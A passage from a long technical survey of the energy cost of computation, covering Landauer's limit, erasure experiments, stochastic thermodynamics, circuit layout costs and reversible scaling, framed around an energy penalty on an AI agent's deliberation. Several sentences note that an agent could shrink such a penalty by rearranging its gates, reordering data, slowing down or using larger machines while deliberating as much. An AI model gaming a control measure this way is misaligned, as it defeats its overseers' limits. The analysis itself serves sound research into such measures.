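For a bit whose value is known with an error probability of one in a thousand, the average heat drawn from the surroundings approaches 0.685 kT, compared with 0.693 kT for a perfectly known bit. Running the process backwards returns this heat to the surroundings. Random variations in the field, however large, do not affect the result if they are independent of the particle's position, because only the field's average strength matters.

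Myrvold and Norton (2023) then compared their assumptions in *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* and agreed that their results are compatible. Myrvold calculates only the entropy created within the manipulated system, whereas Norton also includes whatever does the manipulating, which in the example is the equipment that changes the field. Myrvold does not endorse the claim that every step costs energy, but his proof does not refute it.

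That narrows the question to how the driver's losses grow with the length of the computation. A driver that has to stop and lock after each step creates entropy at every step. By Norton's own formula, a driver that drifts through a million steps and locks only at the end has to create just enough entropy to make the end more likely than the beginning.

### The cost of starting again

The fully Brownian computer has no outside driver, so the argument about it concerns what happens after the computation. Norton considers its wandering thermodynamically irreversible and compares it to a gas expanding into a vacuum. The machine begins in one state and spreads over all t states in its chain, which creates k ln t of entropy. Returning it to the first state for reuse takes at least kT ln t of work.

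For a trillion steps, kT ln t is only 28 kT, and making the computation a thousand times longer would add 7 kT. If this is the true minimum, measuring energy would hardly help distinguish a short deliberation from a very long one, even though deliberating would always use some energy.

Doty and colleagues describe a stronger claim by Philipp Strasberg and colleagues (2015), that each step must dissipate some constant amount of energy if the length of the computation isn't known in advance. It usually isn't, because no general method can predict when a program will halt. *What would it take to build a thermodynamically reversible Universal Turing machine?* (2021) finds a related difficulty in a detailed molecular design, where it would be extremely hard to devise a procedure that reversibly carries out a calculation of unknown length. If the program never reaches its halting state, the computation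 grows in an uncontrolled and irreversible way as the force driving it passes through zero.

The sampling machine designed by Doty and colleagues avoids the reset because it never needs to return to a particular state. Its states form a long line of layers, and thermal motion carries it back and forth along them. A randomizer in the middle gives each bit of the random input a fresh value as the machine passes through. The computation lies on both sides of the randomizer, followed on each side by a long stretch in which the finished sample stays in the output.

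An observer occasionally checks a three-valued flag that shows whether the machine is in the left output stretch, the right output stretch or neither. After taking a sample on the left, the observer waits for one on the right. The machine must have crossed the randomizer by then, so the new sample is independent of the old one. Each check has at least a one in four chance of success if the observer waits long enough between checks. A second design joins two machines so that one moves forward whenever the other moves back. One of them therefore always has an output ready, but successive samples are only approximately independent.

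Because every state has the same energy, the machine is in equilibrium throughout. The design depends on the same uniform spread over states that makes Norton's piston fail. Only the observer dissipates energy, by recording the sample and a few bits about the flag, and the amount depends on the size of the sample, not on the number of steps.

The table compares these positions for a computation of a trillion steps at 300 kelvin.

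| Assumption | Least energy for t steps | For t = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Every step completed with odds of 20 to 1 (Norton) | t × kT ln 20 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ J |
| Brownian computer with a push of 0.001 kT per step | t × 0.001 kT | 4.1 × 10⁻¹² J |
| Brownian computer with no push, then a reset (Norton) | kT ln t | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Sampler that never resets (Doty and colleagues) | 0 for the machine | 0 for the machine |

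Doty and colleagues chose sampling because it needs no input. A machine that plans or answers questions needs a new input for each task, and their proof does not cover the energy needed to supply it. The design also assumes that the builder knows the longest possible running time and can give every state exactly the same energy. If the running time is unknown, one remedy is to compute the output for every possible random input, but this makes the waiting time grow exponentially. The starting program must be logically reversible, because an irreversible program has states that no real input leads to, and a wandering machine could spend an exponentially long time in these dead ends.

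Condon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the sampler, argue from this result that a computation's total energy use need not be proportional to its number of steps. If the idealized machine counts as physically possible, the result contradicts the view that every computation must use energy for each of its steps. It does not settle the case of an agent that needs the answer to a particular question and then has to start on another.

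### Erasing one bit in the laboratory

Physicists began to test these ideas on single bits in 2012. Antoine Bérut and colleagues, writing in Nature, used a glass bead two micrometres wide, suspended in water and held by a laser. The laser created two adjacent traps, and the bead's position in one or the other represented 0 or 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded movements. Fast erasures released more heat than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, and the average heat fell towards that limit as the cycles became slower.

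Norton denies that this experiment confirms Landauer's principle. In his view, it confirms that halving the space available to a single particle releases kT ln 2 of heat, which nobody had doubted, since the same law applies to every dilute gas. He regards removing the barrier, which let the bead spread over both traps, as the unnecessary step that created the entropy. The experiment therefore shows how much energy this procedure dissipates, but not that every other procedure must dissipate as much. That criticism is fair, because no single experiment can establish a minimum for all possible devices. The measurement does show that a real erasure can come close to the theoretical figure.

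Norton's other criticism, which matters more for an energy meter, is that the experimenters counted the heat released by the bead but not the energy used by the laser or by the motor that moved the apparatus. A one-milliwatt laser emits enough energy each second to erase about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ bits at the Landauer limit, so a meter on the plug would have measured only the equipment's energy use.

Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer made a more precise measurement in 2014, using a smaller particle in a feedback trap. A camera tracks the particle, and a computer applies a voltage that pushes it as a chosen energy landscape would, so the trap has no physical valleys. For very slow erasures, the average work levelled off at 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, which agrees with the predicted 0.69 kT.

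As a control, they had the computer put the particle through similar changes of landscape that did not reduce the number of states it could be in. The average work approached zero as these changes slowed down. Of all the single-bit experiments, this one bears most directly on computing without erasing, because the same particle in the same apparatus took kT ln 2 of work when it lost a bit and almost none when it did not. Like Myrvold's proof, however, the comparison leaves out the driver, in this case the camera, computer and amplifiers, which used vastly more energy than the particle whether or not a bit was lost.

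Individual erasures sometimes took less energy than kT ln 2. This does not contradict Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum for the average. A designer would have to average over many repetitions to infer from heat alone whether a molecular device had erased a bit.

Jeongmin Hong and colleagues (2016) tested the Landauer limit on nanomagnets, which store bits in the direction of their magnetization, as hard disks do. They measured how much energy the magnets lost when a slowly changing magnetic field reset them. The loss was consistent with the limit to within two standard deviations, so the evidence for the limit no longer came only from beads in water but also from a system closer to real memory.

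### Computing and moving bits below the limit

Another experiment from 2016 appeared to break the limit. Miquel López-Suárez, Igor Neri and Luca Gammaitoni built an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, from a microscopic cantilever. The inputs were voltages on nearby electrodes, which bent the cantilever, and its position gave the output. OR loses as much information as AND, so a gate that replaced two random inputs with the output would have to release at least 0.82 kT on average. When they bent the cantilever slowly enough, it released far less than that, and they concluded that irreversible gates have no such minimum.

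The conclusion depends on whether the gate lost any information. The two input voltages were still present when the output appeared, so anyone could still read the inputs. In that respect the cantilever works like the AND gate that keeps both inputs and writes the output on a blank line, which discards nothing and has a Landauer minimum of zero. Erasing the inputs would have been a separate operation in the circuits that supplied the voltages, and the experiment did not measure the heat there. On this reading, the result agrees with Landauer's principle and supports Bennett's claim that evaluating a function need not dissipate kT ln 2 as long as the machine keeps the inputs.

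The most relevant measurements for Norton's argument come from superconducting circuits, because these moved bits continuously at gigahertz speeds. In December 2025 physicists reported tests of two circular shift registers, which pass stored bits from one position to the next around a ring. Each bit was a Josephson vortex, a tiny whirl of current that can travel along a line of superconducting junctions. The physicists used the current through the ring and the voltage across it to calculate the energy lost per shift.

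In a ring of identical sections, moving a bit by one position used less than kT ln 2 of energy as long as each shift took at least 0.7 nanoseconds (at most about 1.4 billion shifts per second). Faster shifts used more. This result contradicts von Neumann's minimum of kT ln 2 for every transmission of a bit, but not Landauer's principle, because shifting a bit erases nothing.

The result is consistent with Norton's formula, which requires 3 kT for even modest odds of completion, if the whole journey counts as the process. If each shift released exactly kT ln 2, the formula would give odds of only 2 to 1 that a single shift had gone forward. After 20 shifts, the vortex would have released 13.9 kT, and the odds that it was 20 places ahead rather than back where it started would be 2²⁰, or about a million to one. The ring never has to finish one shift before starting the next, so it can get its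 reliability from the energy released over the whole journey. An ordinary processor cannot do the same, because it waits for each group of gates to settle before the next group uses their outputs.

The other ring alternated ordinary sections with nSQUIDs, superconducting devices whose energy landscape has two adjustable valleys. Engineers had proposed nSQUIDs as parts for reversible computers, but this ring never lost less than about 16 times kT ln 2 per shift. The physicists attributed the loss to energy barriers where the two kinds of section meet, which made the vortices speed up and slow down. If a designer set an energy penalty using the uniform ring, the penalty for each shift in the nSQUID ring would be at least 16 times as large, even though both rings did the same thing to the data.

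## Why computers that must finish on time pay more than the minimum (2010–2026)

Landauer's principle does not explain why one of the two superconducting rings lost so much more energy per shift than the other. The tools for explaining it come from stochastic thermodynamics, which can deal with systems that change quickly and are far from equilibrium. The older theory mostly dealt with systems that change infinitely slowly. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues point out in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023) that such a system never finishes a computation.

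The new theory starts from an accounting rule:

entropy production = heat/kT − Landauer cost

The Landauer cost is the drop in the entropy of the computer's states, measured here in nats. Suppose a machine quickly erases a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and releases 2 kT of heat. The Landauer cost is about 0.69, and the remaining 1.31 is entropy production. A later process could in principle recover the work that corresponds to the Landauer cost, but the work that corresponds to entropy production is lost. Under the second law, average entropy production is never negative.

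### Losing information without losing work

The rule separates two kinds of irreversibility that earlier writers had often run together. Maroney, in *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility*, argues that neither implies the other. Condon and colleagues give the example of making a random bit and then erasing it. In Maroney's model of a bit, a molecule in a box with a movable partition, the sequence runs as follows:

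1. The molecule starts in the left half, which represents 0. It slowly pushes the partition to the right-hand end, takes in kT ln 2 of heat and delivers it as work.
2. The operator removes the partition, waits, and puts it back in the middle. The bit is now equally likely to be 0 or 1.
3. To erase it, the operator takes the partition out, inserts it at the right-hand end and slowly pushes it back to the middle. This takes kT ln 2 of work, which leaves as heat.

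The box and its surroundings both end in the state they started in. Step 3 is logically irreversible, but none of the steps produces entropy. Condon and colleagues compare the sequence to taking out a loan and paying it back.

Destroying a bit's value doesn't have to release heat. Suppose a molecule stores the bit by being on the left or right of a partition in a box. If the operator removes the partition, waits and puts it back, a random value replaces the old one, with no work done and no heat exchanged. Ordinary erasure releases heat in a later step, when the operator compresses the molecule into a standard position, so the minimum applies to making memory blank.

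Maroney extends this to whole programs. A machine could run an ordinary irreversible program, copy the answer, and run the physical process backwards to recover the heat. If it divides 45 by 8 and discards the remainder, it ends with the answer, 5, and a random number from 40 to 47, any of which would have given that answer. Maroney considers Bennett's reversible method much better in practice, because his own works only if the designer has matched every operation to the probabilities of its inputs.

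Sagawa (2013), in *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited*, concludes that any logically irreversible computation can be thermodynamically reversible if it runs slowly enough. Entropy moves from the memory to the surroundings, but the total stays the same. The required time can be very long for a memory that stores a bit as a particle in one of two energy valleys separated by a hill. The hill has to change slowly compared with the time the particle takes to cross it. That crossing time grows exponentially with the hill's height, and a reliable memory needs a high hill.

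The opposite case is an operation that is logically reversible but still wastes work. Condon and colleagues imagine that Eve sends copies of one random bit to Alice and Bob, who are far apart and cannot communicate. Alice then erases her copy. Bob still has the bit, so no information is lost and the Landauer minimum for the pair is zero. But Alice has to use a procedure that works for either value, and it releases kT ln 2 of heat. If she could use Bob's copy to cancel her own, she would not have to release any heat.

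| Operation | Logically reversible? | Landauer cost | Heat released | Entropy production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly making a random bit from a 0 | Yes | −1 bit | −kT ln 2 | 0 |
| Slowly erasing a random bit | No | 1 bit | kT ln 2 | 0 |
| Quickly erasing a random bit | No | 1 bit | More than kT ln 2 | More than 0 |
| Slowly erasing one of two copies, without access to the other | Yes | 0 | kT ln 2 | 1 bit |

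### Finishing in a limited time

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least work needed to erase a fair bit in a time τ. Their model is a particle that moves through a fluid and represents 0 on one side and 1 on the other, with an operator who can reshape its energy landscape at will. The least average work W satisfies

ln 2 + t₀/2τ ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2t₀/τ

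Here t₀ is the variance of the particle's position divided by its diffusion coefficient, which is roughly the time the particle takes to diffuse from one side to the other.

The extra term comes from friction. To move a particle a distance d in time τ, a force has to overcome drag proportional to the speed, d/τ. The work is force times distance, so it is proportional to d²/τ.

| Time allowed | Least work for one erasure |
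|---|---|
| 100 t₀ | 0.70 to 0.71 kT |
| t₀ | 1.2 to 2.7 kT |
| t₀/100 | 51 to 201 kT |

The two limits differ by a factor of four because an operator who must erase quickly can save work by pushing the particle only just over the boundary. This halves the average distance and reduces the friction loss to a quarter. At very short times the true minimum approaches the lower limit. Proesmans and colleagues compared three laboratory erasures with the optimum, including the bead experiment of 2012 and the feedback trap of 2014, and found that the extra work was three to six times the minimum.

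The size of the extra term depends on the device. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) gives one value, derived from quantum mechanics, of about 2.58ħ/τ. For an erasure that takes a nanosecond, this is 2.7 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, a ten-thousandth of the Landauer limit. Fast erasure therefore need not take much extra energy, though it does in devices with a lot of friction.

A more general result, called a speed limit theorem, applies to any system that jumps at random between separate states, under certain technical conditions:

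entropy production ≥ (Σ|p_before − p_after|)²/2A

The sum runs over the states and measures how much their probabilities change in total, and A is the average number of jumps during the process. Erasing a fair bit raises the probability of 0 by ½ and lowers that of 1 by ½, so the sum is 1. The system must then produce at least 0.5k of entropy if it jumps only once on average, or at least 0.005k if it has time for an average of a hundred jumps.

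Precision also requires dissipation. The first thermodynamic uncertainty relation applies to systems running in a steady state away from equilibrium, and to any quantity that accumulates in one direction, such as the distance a molecular motor has travelled. The system must produce entropy of at least 2k times the square of the quantity's average divided by its variance, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A motor whose distance varies by only 1% from run to run must therefore produce at least 20,000k of entropy per run, which corresponds to dissipating 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at 300 kelvin. Norton had reached a related conclusion by a different route when he argued that a process must dissipate a lot of energy to progress reliably despite fluctuations.

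### Inputs with the wrong frequencies

A machine can also lose work when its inputs differ from those it suits best. Maroney shows how an operator can erase a bit that is 0 with probability 0.9 with an average of only 0.325 kT of work. The operator first slowly moves the partition from the middle to nine tenths of the way from the left end. This yields 0.588 kT if the molecule is on the left (0) and takes 1.609 kT if it is on the right (1), for an average yield of 0.368 kT. The usual erasure then takes 0.693 kT.

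The operator does not need to know where the molecule is, but the procedure suits only one set of odds. If the odds are different, the extra entropy production is

mismatch cost = D(p‖q) − D(p′‖q′)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p is the actual input distribution, and q is the input distribution for which the device produces the least entropy. The operation turns p and q into p′ and q′. In an erasure every input ends as 0, so p′ and q′ are identical and the second term is zero.

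| Bit the eraser suits best | Bit it receives | Landauer cost | Heat | Mismatch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 half the time | 0 half the time | 0.693 | 0.693 kT | 0 |
| 0 half the time | 0 nine times in ten | 0.325 | 0.693 kT | 0.368 |
| 0 nine times in ten | 0 nine times in ten | 0.325 | 0.325 kT | 0 |
| 0 nine times in ten | 0 half the time | 0.693 | 1.204 kT | 0.511 |
| 0 nine times in ten | 0 one time in ten | 0.325 | 2.083 kT | 1.758 |

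In the last three rows, the same device performs the same operation, but the heat it gives off varies by a factor of six. The cases with the most and least heat have the same Landauer cost.

The formula holds for whole algorithms as well as single bits. Abeywardena and Draper (2026), in *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing*, applied it to a decoder, a program that reconstructs data lost in transmission. Their example sends four bits of data as seven, some of which the channel erases. Even for this tiny code, the main program has more than 4.2 million possible states. They modelled different kinds of hardware by changing q, and found that the thermodynamic cost of identical decoding steps varied with the hardware. It also differed between patterns of lost bits that the decoder could repair and those it could not.

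Residual entropy production is Wolpert's term for whatever remains after the Landauer cost and the mismatch cost, and it depends on the details of the hardware. In ordinary chips, its sources include charging and discharging capacitors and current leaking through transistors. The mismatch costs in the table are all below 2k, while ordinary chips release far more than a few kT per operation, so most of their heat belongs to this residual part.

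### Gates that respond only to their own wires

Alice's wasted bit is an example of a modularity cost. Each part of a computer acts on a few wires at a time and cannot use information held elsewhere. When a gate operates, it produces at least as much entropy as the drop in mutual information between its wires and the rest of the machine. Mutual information measures how much one set of values reveals about another. In Alice's case, it falls from 1 bit to 0.

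The waste grows with duplication. If a 64-bit register holds 64 copies of one random bit, its entropy is 1 bit. Erasing each bit separately releases at least 64 kT ln 2 of heat, even with perfect devices, and 63 kT ln 2 of that is waste. A circuit that first used one copy to cancel the others could release only kT ln 2, the minimum.

The heat a circuit releases therefore depends on its wiring diagram as well as the function it computes. *Thermodynamics of computing with circuits* (2018) compares a circuit with a single ideal device that maps all the inputs to all the outputs at once. Splitting the computation into gates never lowers the Landauer part of the heat, but it can raise or lower the mismatch part. If the inputs occur with unexpected frequencies, the circuit can release less heat than the single device.

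### Repeating the same clock cycle

Nearly all digital computers run on a clock and repeat the same physical process in every cycle. The probabilities of their states change from one cycle to the next, so a process that suits the first cycle perfectly will generally not suit the second. Schaefer, Ansbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthened second law for periodic processes*, turned this into a minimum that does not depend on the hardware. For N cycles it is

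S(final) − S(initial) + N[S(q̄) − S(q̄ after one cycle)]

where S is entropy and q̄ is the average of the probability distributions at the start of each cycle. The minimum is above zero for any run of more than one cycle, unless the cycle is logically reversible or leaves the initial distribution unchanged.

The simplest example is an eraser that runs twice on the same fair bit. The bit is random in the first cycle and certainly 0 in the second. Averaged over both cycles, it is 0 three quarters of the time, so the best single design suits those odds. That design releases 0.288 kT of heat for a 0 and 1.386 kT for a 1, which averages 0.837 kT in the first cycle and 0.288 kT in the second, for a total of 1.125 kT. The bit's entropy has fallen by only 0.693k, so the eraser has produced at least 0.43k of entropy.

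| Cycles | Share of 0s the best design assumes | Total heat | Least entropy production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 kT | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.12 kT | 0.43k |
| 10 | 95% | 1.99 kT | 1.29k |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 4.30 kT | 3.61k |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99995% | 7.75 kT | 7.06k |

This minimum grows very little with the number of cycles, N. Schaefer and colleagues prove that for a machine with M possible states, it is at most 2 ln M + ln N + 1, in units of k. With a megabyte of memory, the first term is about 11 million, and running for a trillion cycles adds only about 28.

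In many machines, the minimum entropy production stops growing as the input gets longer. One example is a three-state machine that reads a binary number digit by digit and reports whether it is divisible by three. With random digits, the minimum levels off at k ln 3, or about 1.1k, so it is the same for a number with a million digits as for one with a trillion. Versions with redundant states do the same job but have a higher minimum on long inputs. The total entropy production of a real machine keeps rising because every cycle adds to the residual part, at a rate that depends on the hardware.

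### Whether Landauer's limit is of any use for real computers

Wolpert and his co-authors call Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers" and criticize the energy measure of Demaine and colleagues for relying on it. The bound is exact only if the designer can use any physical process. Real computers have deadlines and clocks, and their parts exchange information through a limited number of wires. Almost any such constraint makes entropy production positive.

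Their clearest example is a clocked circuit that processes one random input after another. Once it has been running for a while, the probabilities of its states are the same at the end of each full pass as at the beginning. The entropy change over a pass is therefore zero, and so is the Landauer cost. All of the heat the circuit releases comes from entropy production. This is convenient for an energy penalty because a meter can measure the free energy used up over many passes, although no instrument can measure it in a single operation.

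D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, show what the bound can and cannot reveal about a learning program. They studied programs that fit a straight line through zero to n data points, each consisting of two numbers. If the machine discards the data afterwards, the Landauer cost is

n × (entropy of a data point) − (entropy of the fitted slope)

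With 30 bits of entropy per point, a million points require at least 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules at 300 kelvin. The formula is the same whether the program calculates the best slope directly or approaches it by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small corrections using a few fresh points each time. It is based on the input data and treats everything between input and output as a single step, so D'Ambrosia and colleagues present it as a lower bound. They also outline how to add the mismatch cost.

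It is fair to call the limit "almost useless" for predicting a computer's energy use, but it is still a true minimum, and the newer theory keeps it as one term. The newer theory cannot yet predict a chip's heat either, because most of its results are also minimums and an exact figure requires microscopic details of the hardware that are usually unavailable.

### Entropy production as a measure of complexity

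In October 2026 Condon and colleagues proposed treating entropy production as a measure of the resources a computation uses, alongside time and memory. They describe each gate by a heat function Q(x), the average heat the gate releases on input x. This function must obey the rule that Kolchinsky and Wolpert applied to whole Turing machines, here with heat measured in units of kT ln 2.

The best heat function for a gate depends on how often each input occurs:

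Q(x) = log₂(1/(probability that the input was x, given the output))

For example, when an AND gate overwrites two random inputs, an output of 1 could have come from only one pair of inputs, so the gate need not release any heat. An output of 0 could have come from any of three equally likely pairs, so the gate releases log₂ 3, or 1.58 units. This happens three quarters of the time, so the average is 1.19 units, which equals the information lost.

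A circuit can waste work even when all its gates are ideal. Suppose a circuit must compute the AND of n random bits and leave only the answer. It may use only erasers and AND gates that write on a blank wire and release no heat. The obvious layout is a tree, in which the first layer combines the bits in pairs, the next combines the results in pairs, and so on. Another layout is a chain, which combines each bit in turn with the result so far.

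Both layouts use n − 1 AND gates and erase n input bits at one unit each, but their intermediate results differ. In the tree, the first layer produces n/2 results that are each 1 with probability ¼, and erasing each one releases 0.81 units. In the chain, the result after i bits is 1 with probability 2⁻ⁱ. After the first few bits, the result is almost certainly 0, so an eraser designed for that probability releases almost nothing.

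For four inputs, the tree releases 4 + 2 × 0.81 = 5.62 units and the chain releases 4 + 0.81 + 0.54 = 5.35. Both reduce the entropy by 3.66 bits, so the entropy production is 1.96 bits for the tree and 1.69 for the chain. The gap widens quickly as n grows.

| Inputs | Layers, tree | Layers, chain | Entropy production, tree | Entropy production, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.96 bits | 1.69 bits |
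| 16 | 4 | 15 | 7.91 bits | 2.16 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 506 bits | 2.16 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 519,000 bits | 2.16 bits |

The tree's loss is proportional to n, while the chain's never exceeds 2.2 bits. But the tree finishes a million inputs after 20 layers of gates, and the chain needs more than a million layers. This trade-off is separate from friction, since the calculation assumes that every gate works infinitely slowly.

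The number of gates is an equally poor guide to the loss in sorting. Batcher's network, a standard design from 1968, sorts a list with gates that each compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order. For a list of n items, the number of gates grows as n log² n, so a list of a thousand items needs about 23 gates per item and a list of a million needs 96. But if the items are random bits, the entropy production grows only in proportion to n, because most of the gates nearly always receive the same input and their heat functions can be tailored to that input.

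If the same network sorts distinct numbers in random order, most of that advantage disappears and the loss grows as n log² n, in proportion to the number of gates. Adding more gates can then reduce the heat. Condon and colleagues put a second network in front of Batcher's to bring the list almost into order, so that Batcher's gates rarely swap anything. The combined network's heat grows only as n log n. They also describe a sorting circuit with extra working memory whose entropy production is zero.

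### How far the idealized figures can be trusted

These upper limits on the loss assume that an engineer could build a gate with any heat function the second law allows, an assumption Condon and colleagues compare to the physicist's spherical cow. No known law rules out such gates if they work infinitely slowly, but nobody knows how to build them, and present-day transistors release far more heat than the second law requires. The lower limits, such as the one for the tree, do not need this assumption, but they apply only to the circuits in question.

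Choosing the best heat functions is also computationally hard. Condon and colleagues prove this by adding an eraser to the output of an arbitrary circuit. The eraser's best heat function depends on how often the output is 1, so anyone who could always find it exactly could tell whether at least half of all inputs make the output 1. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Even guaranteeing a heat within a fixed multiple of the minimum is intractable, on the standard assumption that no fast randomized method solves every problem in NP.

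Getting within a small fixed amount of the minimum is much easier. The designer runs the circuit on random inputs and counts how often each gate receives each input. For a gate with three input bits, the paper's formula gives about 115,000 trial runs as enough to come within 0.01 bits of the best average heat with 99% probability.

The calculations assume that no copy of the input exists outside the circuit. If one does, as when an agent plans from data that it keeps on a disk, no information is lost overall and all of the heat counts as entropy production. They also assume that the circuit's wires start blank, but in ordinary chips each gate's new output overwrites its old one. Even a NOT gate, which is logically reversible, must then release heat when its inputs are random, because the old output is independent of the new one.

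### What a meter would count

A deadline makes energy a better measure of deliberation in one respect. A reversible machine with unlimited time may search without releasing heat, but a hurried search releases heat because of friction and the need for precision. This makes it easier for energy to pass the first of the four tests, that every computation must use some energy.

The third test, that the same computation should use about the same energy on different machines, becomes harder to pass. Computing the AND of 1,024 random bits releases 1,530 units of heat when the gates are arranged in a tree and 1,026 when the same number of gates are arranged in a chain. An eraser's heat can change sixfold depending on how often each input occurs, and the friction loss doubles when the time allowed is halved. An agent that could choose its own circuits could therefore reduce its energy penalty by rearranging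 its gates, reordering its data or slowing down, while evaluating just as many plans.

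## How slower, larger and colder computers get more computation from the same energy (2000–2026)

A computer can do the same work with less energy by running more slowly, using more hardware or operating in colder surroundings. To see how far these savings go, suppose engineers could build any machine the laws of physics allow and gave it a fixed amount of energy. How much it could compute would depend first on whether it used up the energy or only held it.

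### How energy limits speed

A system with more energy can change faster. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E needs at least h/(4E) to reach a state fully distinguishable from its present one. h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is measured from the system's lowest possible energy.

The proof treats a quantum state as a sum of parts with definite energies. Each part turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the first state and the state at time t is a weighted average of these hands. It is 1 at the start, when all the hands point the same way, and 0 when they cancel out, which makes the two states fully distinguishable. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every hand gives

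real part of overlap ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) × (imaginary part of overlap)

When the overlap is 0, both of its parts are 0, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

This is where the limit of 6 × 10³³ operations per second for one joule comes from. It applies to a system that switches back and forth between two states. A system that runs through a long sequence of different states can reach at most half that rate.

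Lloyd applied the faster rate to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. By E = mc², its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more logic gates makes each gate slower and leaves the total rate unchanged. The laptop could store about 10³¹ bits, but only if all its matter were turned into radiation at 590 million kelvin. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit per atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* uses gravity to derive limits for the laptop that are a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation.

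The machine need not use up the energy it holds, so one joule held for a year would allow up to 1.9 × 10⁴¹ operations and could then go back into the battery. Erasing 3.5 × 10²⁰ random bits at the Landauer limit and 300 kelvin uses up a joule.

Lloyd's laptop would use energy to correct errors, because correcting them means erasing bits. Its surface can radiate away only about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second, so it would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts of power, roughly the output of the Sun.

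A designer might consider penalizing an agent in proportion to the energy it holds multiplied by how long it holds it. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) argues that quantum computers reach the speed limit if the only energy counted is that of the interactions that drive their gates. The smallest possible product of energy and time is then proportional to the number of steps. But a penalty based on this limit would hardly restrain an agent on any other machine, because each joule-second allows so many operations.

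The limit applies to changes between fully distinguishable states, which need not match the steps of a computation. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum machine whose state is a wave spread over many stages of its program at once. As the wave moves along the program, the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many gates the program has. The number of gates per second can therefore exceed any fixed multiple of E/h. The machine needs extra parts to keep track of the program's stages. Jordan concludes that a limit on computing speed requires further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information.

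### Spreading the work over time and hardware

Energy used up follows different rules. Suppose N reversible devices share a computation of M steps and finish it in time t. Each device performs M/N steps, so it runs at M/(Nt) steps per second. In many reversible designs, the energy lost in each step is proportional to this speed. If the constant of proportionality is ε, each step loses εM/(Nt), and all M steps together lose

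E = εM²/(Nt)

The constant ε is measured in joule-seconds. In *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*, Frank derives it for a bit stored as electric charge on a wire. Moving a charge Q through a resistance R in time t′ loses Q²R/t′ of energy, so ε is Q²R.

A device that loses 10⁻¹⁸ joules per step at a billion steps per second has an ε of 10⁻²⁷ joule-seconds. The table shows the energy this device loses in a computation of 10¹⁵ steps. An ordinary machine that erased one random bit per step at the Landauer limit and 300 kelvin would need 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ joules, however slowly it ran.

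| Devices | Time | Steps per second per device | Energy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 1 billion | 10⁻³ J |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1 million | 10⁻⁶ J |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 1 million | 10⁻⁶ J |
| 1 million | 12 days | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ J |

Using a thousand times as much hardware saves exactly as much energy as taking a thousand times as long, and in this ideal model neither saving has a limit. Frank and Ammer describe the same tradeoff in engineering terms. Cutting the energy per operation by a factor of F requires running each device at least F times more slowly, so maintaining the overall speed takes at least F times as many devices.

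Turning the formula round gives the number of steps that a fixed amount of energy can support:

M = √(ENt/ε)

With a hundred times as many devices, an agent can take ten times as many steps by the same deadline using the same energy. But if the hardware and deadline are fixed, doubling the number of steps quadruples the energy, so energy limits search more than it does on an ordinary machine.

Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, applied this to a machine that runs continuously and has to get rid of its heat. Heat leaves through the surface, so the machine's usable power P is proportional to its surface area A, while its number of devices N is proportional to its volume V. An ordinary machine releases a fixed amount of heat per step, so its speed is at most proportional to A. For a reversible machine, the formula above gives a speed proportional to √(PN), and therefore to √(AV). Frank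 had found this scaling earlier, and Earley proved that no design can improve on it.

Earley's example is a ball, one metre in radius, made of molecular devices. Each device is 10 nanometres across and makes one random jump per second, forwards or backwards. The ball's surface radiates 500 watts per square metre. The second row of the table uses the same formula for a ball a hundred times as wide, and the last column is for an ordinary machine that erases one random bit per step with the same cooling.

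| Radius | Steps per second, reversible | Energy per step, reversible | Steps per second, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 metres | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻²² J | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

The small reversible machine is no faster than the ordinary one, but the large one is eight times as fast and uses a tenth as much energy per step as the small one. An energy penalty would therefore be smaller for an agent that did the same deliberation on a larger machine of the same design.

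### What stops the savings

Real devices leak. Charge escapes from a wire while a slow step is under way, so the longer a step takes, the more it loses. Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, add this to the loss from switching:

energy lost per step = (signal energy) × (τᵣ/t′ + t′/τₑ)

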